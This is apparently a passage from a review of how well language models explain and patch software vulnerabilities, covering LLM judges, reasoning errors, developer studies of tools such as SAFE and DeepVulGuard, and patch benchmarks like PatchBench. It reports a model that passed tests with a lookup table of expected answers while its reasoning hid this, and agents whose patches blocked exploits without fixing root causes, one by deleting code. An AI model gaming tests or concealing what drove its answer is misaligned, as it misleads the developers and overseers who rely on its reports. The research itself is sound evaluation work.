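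### When a judge has the answer

Human experts checked 200 explanations that GPT-5, the judge used by Lu and colleagues, had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. They agreed with it in 94.75% of cases, overruling 1.5% of its acceptances and 9% of its rejections. If those rates also hold for explanations of correct verdicts, about 29% of those explanations give a wrong cause after correcting for the judge's errors, so the errors hardly affect the main result.

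GPT-5 had the true root cause and only had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing, so this accuracy does not mean that it can tell whether an explanation of unfamiliar code is sound. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that a judge with evidence of the known vulnerability agreed with experts on 48 of 50 findings. Such judges are suitable for benchmarks, but a developer with a new alert has no known correct answer to give them.

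Language models can misjudge an analysis of code even when they are given the right answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave three OpenAI models the code, a smaller model's analysis and a reference answer. The three models voted on whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their vote matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

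Two features of this test help explain why its result differs from Lu and colleagues'. Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that an earlier monitor had got wrong. They also told the jury to check only whether the analysis agreed with the reference on the existence, type and exploitability of a vulnerability, not whether it explained the cause correctly. In one case, an analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make `strlen` underestimate the space needed by `strcpy` and `strcat`. That is impossible, because all three functions stop at the first null character. The jury accepted the analysis, which its instructions allowed.

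### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Lu and colleagues identified twelve types of failure in 400 explanations. One is looking at the wrong part of the code. Four are misreadings: of data flow, of control flow, of the logic within a function and of the interaction between functions. Four are errors of logic: ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, starting from a false premise and self-contradiction. The last three are inventing code, building far-fetched attacks on weak clues, and filling space with generic remarks. Misreadings and errors of logic were the most common failures for every model, and inventing code was less common.

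As models improved, their errors may have shifted from false statements about code to omissions and poor judgements. *To Err is Machine* (2024) found that 80 of 159 explanations of a bounds check or null check were wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) report that when a recent DeepSeek model audited 30 pairs of functions, its statements about individual pieces of code were almost always right, and its mistakes were omissions and poor judgements. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives an example of an omission. A model correctly described two loop conditions, `str[i] != 0` and `i < len`, but missed that the first one reads past the end of the string if the loop starts at or beyond `len`.

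Some false premises also mislead models more than others. Liu and Gao ran a program analyser on vulnerable and patched functions and gave its notes to the models, sometimes adding a false one. Compared with true notes about the same operations, notes falsely stating that a missing check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. Notes falsely stating that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models often found the check and contradicted the note.

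Verifying each claim separately seems to help. Liu and Gao had one model check each note against the code in a separate call, then showed it which notes had failed. Its accuracy with false assurances rose by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant. Telling models in the prompt to be sceptical did not work reliably.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a stricter approach for Android drivers. The language model writes code that expresses its assumptions about how a driver runs, and a conventional analyser uses that code to determine whether a warning is real. When the language model made the final decision instead, it did not remove any more false alarms, and it discarded some confirmed bugs.

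### Training a model to cite its own steps

Lu and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning itself. Their method, DAGVul, trains a model to write its analysis as numbered steps, each of which names the earlier steps it depends on. The first steps may contain only facts from the code. Later ones draw inferences, and the last ones conclude either that there is a confirmed vulnerability or that the code is safe. For `read_name`, the analysis might be:

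1. `name` holds 64 bytes.
2. `len` comes from the first byte of the packet.
3. From step 2, `len` can be as high as 255.
4. From steps 1 and 3, `memcpy` can write past the end of `name`.

The steps form a *directed acyclic graph*, a network of one-way links with no loops. Training first has the model imitate about 8,000 such graphs and then rewards it with

R = w₁ × (1 if every line of reasoning reaches a conclusion) + w₂ × (1 if the conclusion matches the known answer)

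where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. Software checks the first condition and a language model judges the second.

The table gives the reasoning F1 on 114 functions from another dataset when the models had no hint about the type of weakness.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt, no training | 65.7% | 39.6% |
| Linked steps, no training | 60.4% | 35.9% |
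| Ordinary steps, reinforcement learning | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| DAGVul | 71.0% | 61.1% |

Asking for linked steps without training made both models worse, so the benefit depends on training. The comparison with reinforcement learning on ordinary steps is the best evidence that the links themselves help. DAGVul also made Qwen3-8B less likely to report a vulnerability. The figures imply that the trained model correctly explained 33 of 57 vulnerabilities with 3 false alarms, while the untrained model correctly explained 44 with 33 false alarms.

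With a hint, DAGVul raised the Llama model's score to 78.9%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result of 76.1%, but a gap that small means little with 114 functions. Qwen3-8B's corresponding score of 77.5% is less reliable. The model's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with only 76 scored functions, so Lu and colleagues seem to have left out a third of the outputs because they could not grade them.

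DAGVul checks that each step names its sources, but not that the step follows from them. Step 4 above would have the same form even if step 1 wrongly gave the array's size as 640 bytes. Access to more code may matter more than the form of the reasoning. In a brief test without hints, Lu and colleagues let the coding agents Claude Code and Codex search the whole project, and the agents scored 78.5% and 81.4%.

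### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

All of these studies measure whether explanations are correct about the code, not whether they are faithful to the model.

Li and colleagues looked for evidence of faithfulness in the DeepSeek model's responses to 200 security tasks. They fed the model's analyses back into it and trained probes on its activations. The probes detected whether an analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the analysis did about as well. Since those words were in the model's input, its activations would contain that information even if the analysis had played no part in the original verdict.

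An intervention provides somewhat better evidence. Li and colleagues held the model's activations constant along the direction that a probe associated with identifying a vulnerability, then had the model answer again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. They could read a clear verdict both before and after in only 36 of the 59 cases, so the true rate of change may be higher. The intervention also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 responses that had one. The p-values were 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the statements, without correction for multiple tests, so the results are suggestive at best.

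Even a clear result would not show that the written reasoning affects the answer. The intervention was active both while the model read the code and while it wrote, so it could have changed the reasoning and the verdict separately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this link, and propose editing the reasoning directly. In an analysis of `read_name`, for example, a researcher could replace "nothing limits `len`" with "line 4 limits `len` to 64" and let the model continue. If the verdict stayed the same, it probably did not depend on that sentence.

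There is evidence from code generation that a model's answer can depart from its reasoning. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on how likely a model's answer is to break a given rule, and applies it to two models that drafted code in their reasoning before giving a final version. When the draft was secure, the final answer still carried a certified risk of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, which a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

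A model's written reasoning can also leave out what produced the answer. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model asked to repair a faulty program could see the tests, and it made them pass with a lookup table of the expected answers. Its written reasoning discussed edge cases in general terms and never mentioned the test inputs.

### The case for self-explanations

These failures don't mean that models' explanations of themselves are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. They had other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and measured

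gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is 33%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs that differed in at most two features, self-explanations gave gains of 11% to 37%. Most inputs described people, and the models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them.

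Explanations that lead to useful predictions may not be evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced models' own explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer, and these provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit could therefore come from a sensible account of how anyone might reach that answer.

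None of the inputs were code, and code is probably a harder case. An explanation of a medical prediction can list a few features, while an explanation of a vulnerability may depend on the order of operations across several functions. Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions would be a natural way to test explanations of code. If a model's explanation is that `read_name` is vulnerable because nothing limits `len`, a reader should expect the model to classify the function as safe once someone adds the limit. In Hu and colleagues' audit, the models flagged both versions in 33% to 58% of pairs. This is limited evidence against the explanations, because many of them named a weakness other than the one patched, and the patch might not have removed it.

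Anyone running this test would need to choose the predictors carefully. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models acting as predictors often seem to solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. A predictor that can find the bug unaided will correctly predict most of a good detector's verdicts, which would make the explanation look less useful than it is. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the original model was wrong, since its behaviour there is harder to guess. Another option is to use human readers, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did alongside LLM judges. Mayne and colleagues describe that study's results as positive.

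A more direct approach is to ask the model for a small edit that would change its verdict, then make the edit and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeeded at this much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. For `read_name`, a developer could check whether the proposed edit changes the verdict and whether it removes the overflow. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same input, so one run would not be enough. If the detector had already called the original function safe in three runs out of ten, a single "safe" after the edit would be weak evidence that the edit made the difference.

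## Do explanations help developers?

A faithful and correct explanation may not change a developer's decision. To find out whether explanations help, researchers can ask developers whether they like the explanations and trust the alerts more, or measure how quickly and correctly they decide. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, a fluent explanation of a false alarm might please a developer, increase their trust and save them time, but lead them to "fix" code that was already safe.

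### What practitioners say they want

*Practitioners' Perceptions of the Goals and Visual Explanations of Defect Prediction Models* (Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy, 2021) reports a survey of 50 software practitioners about three uses of defect prediction: ranking files by risk, learning which characteristics have been associated with past defects, and explaining why a model flagged a particular file. Between 82% and 84% of respondents found each use valuable, and 74% to 78% were willing to adopt it. By contrast, of the 96 defect-prediction papers from 2015 to 2020 that the team reviewed, 91% aimed to predict defects and only 4% aimed to explain individual predictions.

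Respondents also rated example charts from eight techniques. They liked LIME best for explaining a single prediction, with 66% to 78% approving of it, depending on whether they were asked about usefulness, insight or quality. A year earlier, Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and others had found that LIME's explanation of a prediction changed when they regenerated it, which a single chart cannot show.

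In the comments, one respondent found LIME easy to understand because "we just want to know what's already ok and what's need to improve", but also complained of being too tired to read ten charts for ten files. The same person called Anchor, which returns a short if-then rule, "exactly what I need". This respondent hoped to learn what to improve, but both techniques identify only what affected the model's prediction.

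For patches, developers seem to want tests more than explanations. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports a June 2021 survey of 103 practitioners, most of them developers, about automated program repair. When given a list of things that might increase trust in a patch, 93% of respondents chose additional test cases. Only eight people mentioned an explanation of the patch when an open question asked what else would help.

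Those two figures aren't comparable, because people readily agree with listed items but seldom add their own. In answer to the same open question, 17 people mentioned extensive validation with tests and analysis tools, and ten mentioned inspecting the patch by hand. So explanations were about half as popular as further validation. When Noller and colleagues asked what other evidence should come with a patch, the most common answer, from ten people, was a summary of the fix that included the root cause.

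In the survey, 72% of developers were willing to review machine-generated patches, but 72% would look at no more than five before losing trust or interest. If a tool's first few patches are wrong, developers may therefore never read its explanations of later ones.

By 2025 many security practitioners were using language models daily. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) surveyed 60 practitioners in 27 countries between March and May of that year. Of the 51 who had used AI tools to manage software vulnerabilities, 69% were satisfied, but 80% treated the output as a recommendation that a person still had to review. Only 6%, or about three people, let the tools make decisions with minimal oversight.

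Most respondents who described how they checked a language model's output compared it with something outside the model. They consulted security standards, ran a conventional analyser such as SonarQube, or tried to reproduce the vulnerability in an isolated environment. But one respondent said "if it makes sense to me, I trust it", which is a much weaker check that a plausible but wrong explanation would pass. False positives and invented findings were the most common complaint, and one respondent spent five hours testing an alert before concluding that it was a non-issue.

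Kholoosi and colleagues recruited all their participants through a freelancing website. People who know that careful checking is good practice may also overstate how much they do. Surveys like these are good evidence of what practitioners value, but they can't show whether explanations improve decisions.

### DeepVulGuard at Microsoft

Watching developers work provides better evidence. For *Closing the Gap* (2024), Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues built DeepVulGuard, an extension for VS Code. A fine-tuned CodeBERT model flags suspicious code, and then GPT-4 filters out the alerts it classifies as false, explains the rest and suggests fixes. On SVEN, a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, 80% of the tool's alerts were correct, but it found only 32% of the vulnerabilities.

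Seventeen professional developers at Microsoft ran DeepVulGuard on projects they worked on or knew well, thinking aloud as they read the results. They commented directly on 51 alerts and 24 fixes, and considered about nine of the alerts (18%) useful. They attributed most of the other alerts to missing context, such as a check in a calling function, and the rest to harmless patterns that the tool had wrongly flagged as vulnerabilities.

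For example, DeepVulGuard warned that a C# function could redirect users to a malicious website, but the developer knew the web address came from a database that outsiders could not change. GPT-4 was given only a snippet of code that did not include this information, so a better-written explanation would not have corrected the error.

The 18% depends partly on which warnings developers chose to dismiss, so it doesn't exactly measure accuracy. One developer agreed that a file containing a secret key was a vulnerability but dismissed the warning because an attacker who could read that file could already read many others. Developers can also dismiss real vulnerabilities by mistake. But such cases can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 80% on the benchmark and 18% in use. Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the gap partly to programming languages, since most participants used TypeScript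 or C#, which made up only 6% of the training data.

About 35% of the developers' comments on the explanations were positive, 42% complained of too much text, 11% found the wording too general, and 11% pointed out that the explanation contradicted the suggested fix. For example, one explanation warned against using the function `btoa`, but the fix used it. These are shares of comments, so a few developers who commented often could have a large effect on them.

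Some developers preferred to learn what was wrong by reading the fix. One said they usually read "one or two lines" of an explanation and then stopped. In 14% of the comments on fixes, developers said that comparing the old and new code helped them understand the root cause. A patch can therefore serve as an explanation even if the developer doesn't apply it.

DeepVulGuard also showed a confidence score for each alert. In 44% of the comments on this feature, developers used the score to decide which alerts mattered most, and in 39% they were confused about what it meant. The score estimates how likely the alert is to be real, not how much damage the vulnerability could do, so a developer who sorts by confidence could leave the most dangerous problem until last. High scores on false alarms also made developers trust the tool less.

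Developers considered only six of the 24 fixes useful and free of significant problems. Five would have worked but did not suit the project, for example because they added a function for cleaning input when the project already had one. Another five did not address the vulnerability. The tool inserted four incorrectly, two broke other functions, and two contained only comments telling the developer what to do.

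Despite all this, 59% of the participants said they would keep using the tool. They rated the alerts 2.5 out of 5 for usefulness and the fixes 2 out of 5. They may have been judging the idea more than the results, or being polite to the researchers who had built the tool and were interviewing them. The study had no group that saw alerts without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

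### SAFE's first users

The most extensive work on this question concerns SAFE, a plugin for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA. SAFE uses a conventional program analyser to detect possible vulnerabilities and a language model only to explain the analyser's findings. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies, the first of which compared a prototype with Qodana, an existing analyser plugin.

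Twenty students and professionals looked at screenshots from both tools and judged whether each reported vulnerability was real. Ten saw the prototype first and ten saw Qodana first.

| Group | Correct with the prototype | Correct with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the prototype first | 52% | 56% |
| Saw Qodana first | 30% | 24% |

Each group was similarly accurate with both tools, but the first group was about twice as accurate as the second. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people saw the tools. Reading the prototype's explanations first might have taught people something they could apply to Qodana's warnings. But with only ten people in each group, the first group may have happened to include people who were better at judging security problems. Either way, a difference this large between the groups would hide any modest effect of the explanations.

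Participants preferred the prototype, however. They gave its explanations an average of 4.24 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.45 for Qodana's, and 13 of the 20 chose it as their favourite. Their accuracy in judging the findings was nearly the same with both tools, averaging 41% with the prototype and 40% with Qodana across both groups.

The study also found that the fixed structure of the prototype's explanations sometimes led GPT-4 to explain a false alarm as though it were a real vulnerability. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which had the same problem. Four experienced security trainers rated its explanations on five criteria. They rated all of them "good" or better for being free of invented information, and 90% "good" or better for accuracy. But when SAFE's developers read the explanations,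 they noticed that even those of false alarms implied a vulnerability.

These findings are compatible because an explanation can describe every line of a function correctly and still support the wrong verdict. Ratings of whether the text matches the code may therefore miss the error that matters most to a developer, who has to decide whether the alert is real.

The second user study was a workshop in which 19 people from industry and research tried the plugin on real findings. They especially valued a step-by-step view of how unsafe data moves through the code. However, they thought there was too much text, and they wanted suggested fixes based on their own code instead of generic examples.

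Only six of them completed the survey, but one response shows that someone can trust a tool without finding it useful. The most experienced respondent rated the plugin "rather not useful" but gave the highest trust rating. This person trusted the established analyser behind it, but pointed out that people often lack the motivation to start reviewing a thousand findings. Better explanations of each finding would not give them that motivation.

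### The 2026 experiment

Johnson and colleagues then redesigned SAFE. Each explanation now starts with a one-sentence summary and puts the longest material behind a button. An agent writes the explanation after looking up the rule that triggered the alert and reading the relevant code in the project. The agent cannot change code or overrule the analyser.

The team compared the redesign with the earlier version in a crossover experiment, in which all 24 participants used both. Each participant worked on two sets of five findings, one with each version. The order, and which set went with which version, varied between participants. The findings came from an unpublished Java application, so its code was unlikely to be in the language models' training data. Five of the ten findings were real vulnerabilities and five were false alarms. Participants had 15 minutes per set to judge the findings and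 propose fixes.

| Measure | Earlier version | Redesign | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |
| Correct fixes proposed for real vulnerabilities | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |

The usability score comes from a standard ten-question survey, and its rise is the only statistically significant result in the table. Participants found the redesign more pleasant and easier to use, but the survey does not measure whether they made better decisions.

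The most encouraging result was in the quality of the proposed fixes. Two coders graded each proposal on a four-level scale without knowing which version the participant had used, and the odds of a higher grade were 2.6 times as great with the redesign. The share of correct fixes rose less than that. It roughly doubled, which would mean an increase from about 6 correct fixes to 13 if the 64 graded cases were evenly divided between the versions. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the data are also compatible with no improvement.

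Even if the improvement is real, participants may not have understood the vulnerabilities better. Every explanation in the redesign includes a fix for the specific finding, so some participants may have repeated the tool's suggestion. Doing so would help a developer when the suggestion is right but cause harm when it is wrong.

Verdicts were slightly more accurate with the redesign, but Johnson and colleagues call this result uninformative. Participants recorded only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, about two and a half per person with each version. The time limit made missing decisions almost inevitable, since five findings take 17.5 minutes at the median of 3.5 minutes each. Individual scores are very noisy because someone who judges two findings can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. One set of findings was also much harder than the other, with 41% of verdicts correct compared with 64%, a bigger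 difference than the one between the versions.

The seven-point difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 points if the 124 decisions are treated as independent. The redesign could therefore have made verdicts anywhere from 11 points less accurate to 25 points more accurate. With a sample this small, the lack of a statistically significant difference is not evidence that the two versions work equally well.

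Even with explanations, participants were little better than chance at telling false alarms from real vulnerabilities. The percentages in the table count "unsure" as wrong. Excluding those answers, participants were right 56% of the time with the earlier version and 63% with the redesign, while guessing would give about 50%. Many were inexperienced, since half had used Java for less than a year and 14 had never used a program analyser, but SAFE is meant for such developers.

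### Trust that should not rise

Participants' trust in the tool's assessment barely changed, rising by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Johnson and colleagues had expected trust to rise because the new explanations link to code that the reader can check. Participants' ratings of whether the tool provided clear next steps rose by 0.67, but this increase was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

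The interviews suggest why it did not. Some participants said that following the data through the code increased their confidence, but others found that the links made their work easier without making the verdict more believable. Twenty of the 24 wanted the final judgement to remain with the developer. Their reasons included false positives, what they learn by reviewing a finding, and their responsibility for the code.

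The explanations may have helped even though overall trust did not change. Five of the ten findings were false alarms, so a general rise in trust would have made some decisions worse. A helpful explanation should increase trust in real findings and reduce it in false ones, and these changes could cancel out in an overall rating. The researchers could have detected this by comparing confidence in each verdict with whether the verdict was correct.

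The experiment also can't show which change helped, because the new version differed in both its layout and the source of its explanations. Participants mostly credited the layout, including the short summary and fixed headings. Only 6 of the 16 participants with usable logs opened the optional long explanation, which suggests that participants had enough text without it. Twelve of the 16 opened explanations of individual steps in the data flow. Both versions explained the findings, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation is better than none.

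### Alerts with and without explanations

Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation*, did make that comparison, though on a very small scale. Maintainers of open-source libraries often fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, so their users don't know they need to update. Sun's team trained a model to recognise these silent fixes and generate a description of the type of vulnerability, its root cause, how an attacker could exploit it and what damage could follow.

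Ten security students judged six code changes that the model had flagged as vulnerability fixes. The model was right about four of them and wrong about two. Five students saw the explanations, and the other five saw only the model's verdict.

| Alerts | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Average time with explanation | Average time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct alerts | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 106 seconds | 127 seconds |
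| Two false alarms | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 148 seconds | 139 seconds |

Together, the five students with explanations gave 23 correct answers out of 30, and the five without gave 19. Accepting every alert would have given 20. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or time, as expected with such small groups.

They nevertheless conclude that irrelevant explanations are worse than none. Their screen recordings suggest that explanations of the false alarms confused students, who also rated those tasks as harder. But the results in the table give this conclusion little support. On the false alarms, students with explanations took nine seconds longer on average than those without, and gave one more correct answer.

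The explanations may have been too generic to help students spot a false alarm. The model gave improper input validation as the root cause for five of the six changes, including one of the two false alarms. Students who learned to trust that explanation on the correct alerts would have had no reason to doubt it on the false one.

Larger gains in speed have come from tools that do more than explain. Steenhoek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with six developers and a single vulnerability. The developers took 3–4 minutes to diagnose and repair it with an AI tool and 10–15 minutes without one. The tool also located the fault and suggested a repair, so the time saved may have had little to do with explanation.

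### When the explanation is wrong

The most worrying possibility is that developers will rely on wrong explanations. Hu and colleagues' audit found many correct verdicts with unsound reasoning, so developers who don't check the reasoning will often be misled. But few experiments have tested how developers respond to wrong explanations of alerts. Sun's study, which included two false alarms, is among the closest to such a test.

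Experiments on other kinds of coding advice give some reason for concern. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an insecure hashing method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt stopped participants from relying on the advice. In another experiment, with 47 people, developers who used an OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. Two other experiments, with 58 and 25 people, found little or no harm, so the effect probably depends on the task.

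None of these studies tested explanations of alerts about existing code. Developers can compare such explanations with the code, which may make them more critical. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) reports an experiment in which developers judged two incorrect patches more accurately when they had explanations.

A wrong explanation can be hard to notice, as an example from defect prediction shows. *Explaining Code Risk in OSS* (Adejumo and Johnson, 2025) proposes using a language model to explain risk metrics to newcomers to open-source projects. Its example is `Exchange.java`, the file with the most recorded bugs in Apache Camel. The file is *coupled* to 448 other classes, meaning that it uses them or they use it, while the project's average is about 11. ChatGPT correctly calculated that this is 19.4 standard deviations above the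 mean. It then wrote that `Exchange` depends on hundreds of types, although the count also includes classes that use `Exchange`, and advised against adding more dependencies to it.

The other metrics suggest that ChatGPT got the direction of the dependencies wrong. The methods in `Exchange` and all the methods they call total only 26, so the class can hardly depend on hundreds of others. Most of the 448 are probably classes that depend on `Exchange`. The main danger would then be that changing one of its methods breaks code elsewhere. ChatGPT also mentioned this danger, but avoiding new dependencies would do little to prevent it. A newcomer to the project would have trouble telling the good advice from the bad.

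Adejumo and Johnson present this output as a sign that the approach is feasible. They plan an experiment that compares explanations with bare metrics on the quality of people's decisions, the time they take and the errors they make. The experiment would be more informative if some explanations were wrong in this way.

For vulnerabilities, researchers could use `evict_entry`, the function that a language model correctly classified as vulnerable while attributing the vulnerability to a harmless call to `cache_remove`. They could show one group of developers the function with that explanation, a second group the function with the correct explanation and a third group the function with only the classification, then check each group's repairs. If the first group repaired the function less often than the third, the wrong explanation would have been worse than none.

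## What does running the code settle?

A developer could expose the language model's mistake about which call in `evict_entry` frees memory by running the function under AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program and stops it when it misuses memory. If nothing else referred to the evicted entry, the tool would report that the line calling `audit_log` reads `e` after `free(e)` released it. The developer could act on this report without trusting any explanation of the code.

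### What each check establishes

A *proof of concept* is an input or program that triggers a vulnerability when someone runs it. If it works, the fault exists in that version of the program under those conditions. A proof of concept that calls `read_name` directly with a long packet skips any checks in the function's callers, so it doesn't show that an attacker could reach the overflow. Triggering the overflow by sending the packet to the finished program would show that.

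A failed exploit attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The tester may have chosen the wrong input, or the overflow may have overwritten memory that the program never used again, so nothing visible happened. An exploit can even stop working after an unrelated edit moves variables in memory.

A passing test shows that the program behaves as expected in one situation. In a survey of automated program repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) call a test suite an incomplete specification, because a patch can pass every test in the suite and still fail tests outside it. They call this *overfitting*. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct.

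A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the property that someone has stated. For a repaired `read_name`, it might show that `memcpy` never writes more than 64 bytes into `name`. That proof would not show that the function avoids reading past the end of the packet or that it still stores valid names. Gao and colleagues consider the lack of detailed formal specifications a key obstacle to correct repair.

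None of these checks shows that a stated root cause is right. A crash shows where the program failed, but the mistake that led to it may be in a different file.

### Four patches that stop one exploit

Suppose a researcher reports the overflow in `read_name` with a packet containing a 200-byte name. The project also has two tests, which expect the function to reject a 100-byte name and store a 10-byte one. Inserting any of these lines before the copy stops the exploit:

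| Inserted line | 100-byte name | 10-byte name | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (len == 200) return -1;` | Overflows | Stored | Almost every long name still overflows the array |
| `return -1;` | Rejected | Rejected | The function no longer works |
| `if (len > 32) return -1;` | Rejected | Stored | It rejects valid names of 33 to 64 bytes |
| `if (len > sizeof name) return -1;` | Rejected | Stored | A short packet can still cause a read past its end |

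The patch that checks against 32 blocks the exploit and passes both tests, but it breaks the function for some users. A proof that `memcpy` never writes past the end of `name` would succeed for every patch except the one that checks for exactly 200. It would succeed even for the patch that disables the function.

### A crash far from the mistake

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates programs into simple instructions, which its virtual machine runs. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment, a wrong constant made it start packing at 16 arguments instead. A call with exactly 15 arguments was therefore left unpacked, and the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the array's address.

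The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead changed the virtual machine, adding a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the supplied exploit, but a similar assignment could still cause a crash through another routine that lacked the check. If the first argument happened to be an array, it passed the check, and the virtual machine silently used it as the complete list of arguments. In that case, the patch replaced a crash with a wrong answer, which is harder to notice.

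Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked the supplied exploit in 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an earlier benchmark. In 92 of those tasks, the developers' fix was outside the *crash stack*, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed. In 64% of the 92, the agent changed a function on the crash stack and blocked the exploit. Some of these patches may still be valid. In 22% of the 300 tasks, the agent's patch closely resembled the developers' patch, so the model may have remembered some answers from its training data.

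### Checking more than the exploit

Shen and colleagues therefore built a stricter benchmark of 213 tasks in C and C++, all with fixes outside the crash stack. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a memorised patch would no longer work.

They then collected test inputs by *fuzzing*, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Some of these inputs crashed the vulnerable program but not a repaired version that the team had checked by hand. Others were harmless to both. An agent's patch solves a task only if it stops all the collected crashes, gives the same output as the checked repair on the harmless inputs, and passes the project's own tests.

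| Agent | Blocks the supplied exploit | Blocks related crashes too | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Ranking agents by how often they block the supplied exploit can also give the wrong order. When both models ran in the open-source framework OpenHands, GPT-5 blocked the exploit far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

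Testing a repair only on harmless inputs would be just as misleading. RoboDuck, a specialised repair system, passed the checks for normal behaviour in 51.6% of tasks but blocked the supplied exploit in only 46.5%, probably because an unpatched vulnerable program can behave normally on harmless inputs.

Codex produced 81 patches that blocked the supplied exploit but failed another check. In 41 of them, it had added an incomplete local check near the crash. Other agents made cruder mistakes. One stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, by deleting the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so money was not the main constraint.

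Comparing a patch's outputs with those of the checked repair could penalise a valid patch that behaves differently. To check for this, Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and all 18 were wrong. AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) built for crashes found by fuzzing, compares values inside functions instead. Shen and colleagues object that two correct programs can reach the same output through different intermediate values.

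Some bad patches still pass the stricter checks. Shen and colleagues found by manual review that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place, which lowers Codex's score to about 55%. Its score on ordinary vulnerabilities is probably higher, because the benchmark excludes those that an agent could fix by following the crash stack.

A developer fixing a new vulnerability has no checked repair to compare a patch against. They can compare the patched program's output with the vulnerable program's, but a correct patch sometimes has to change the output, as one did in mruby.

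Tests written by a project's maintainers provide another check on a patch. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Northwestern University study of 112 real bugs, which ran the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed these tests only about 61% of the time. For a bug in PHP, one possible patch corrects the logic, while another throws an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which breaks calls that PHP should handle. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, but the second fails the test that the maintainers added with their fix.

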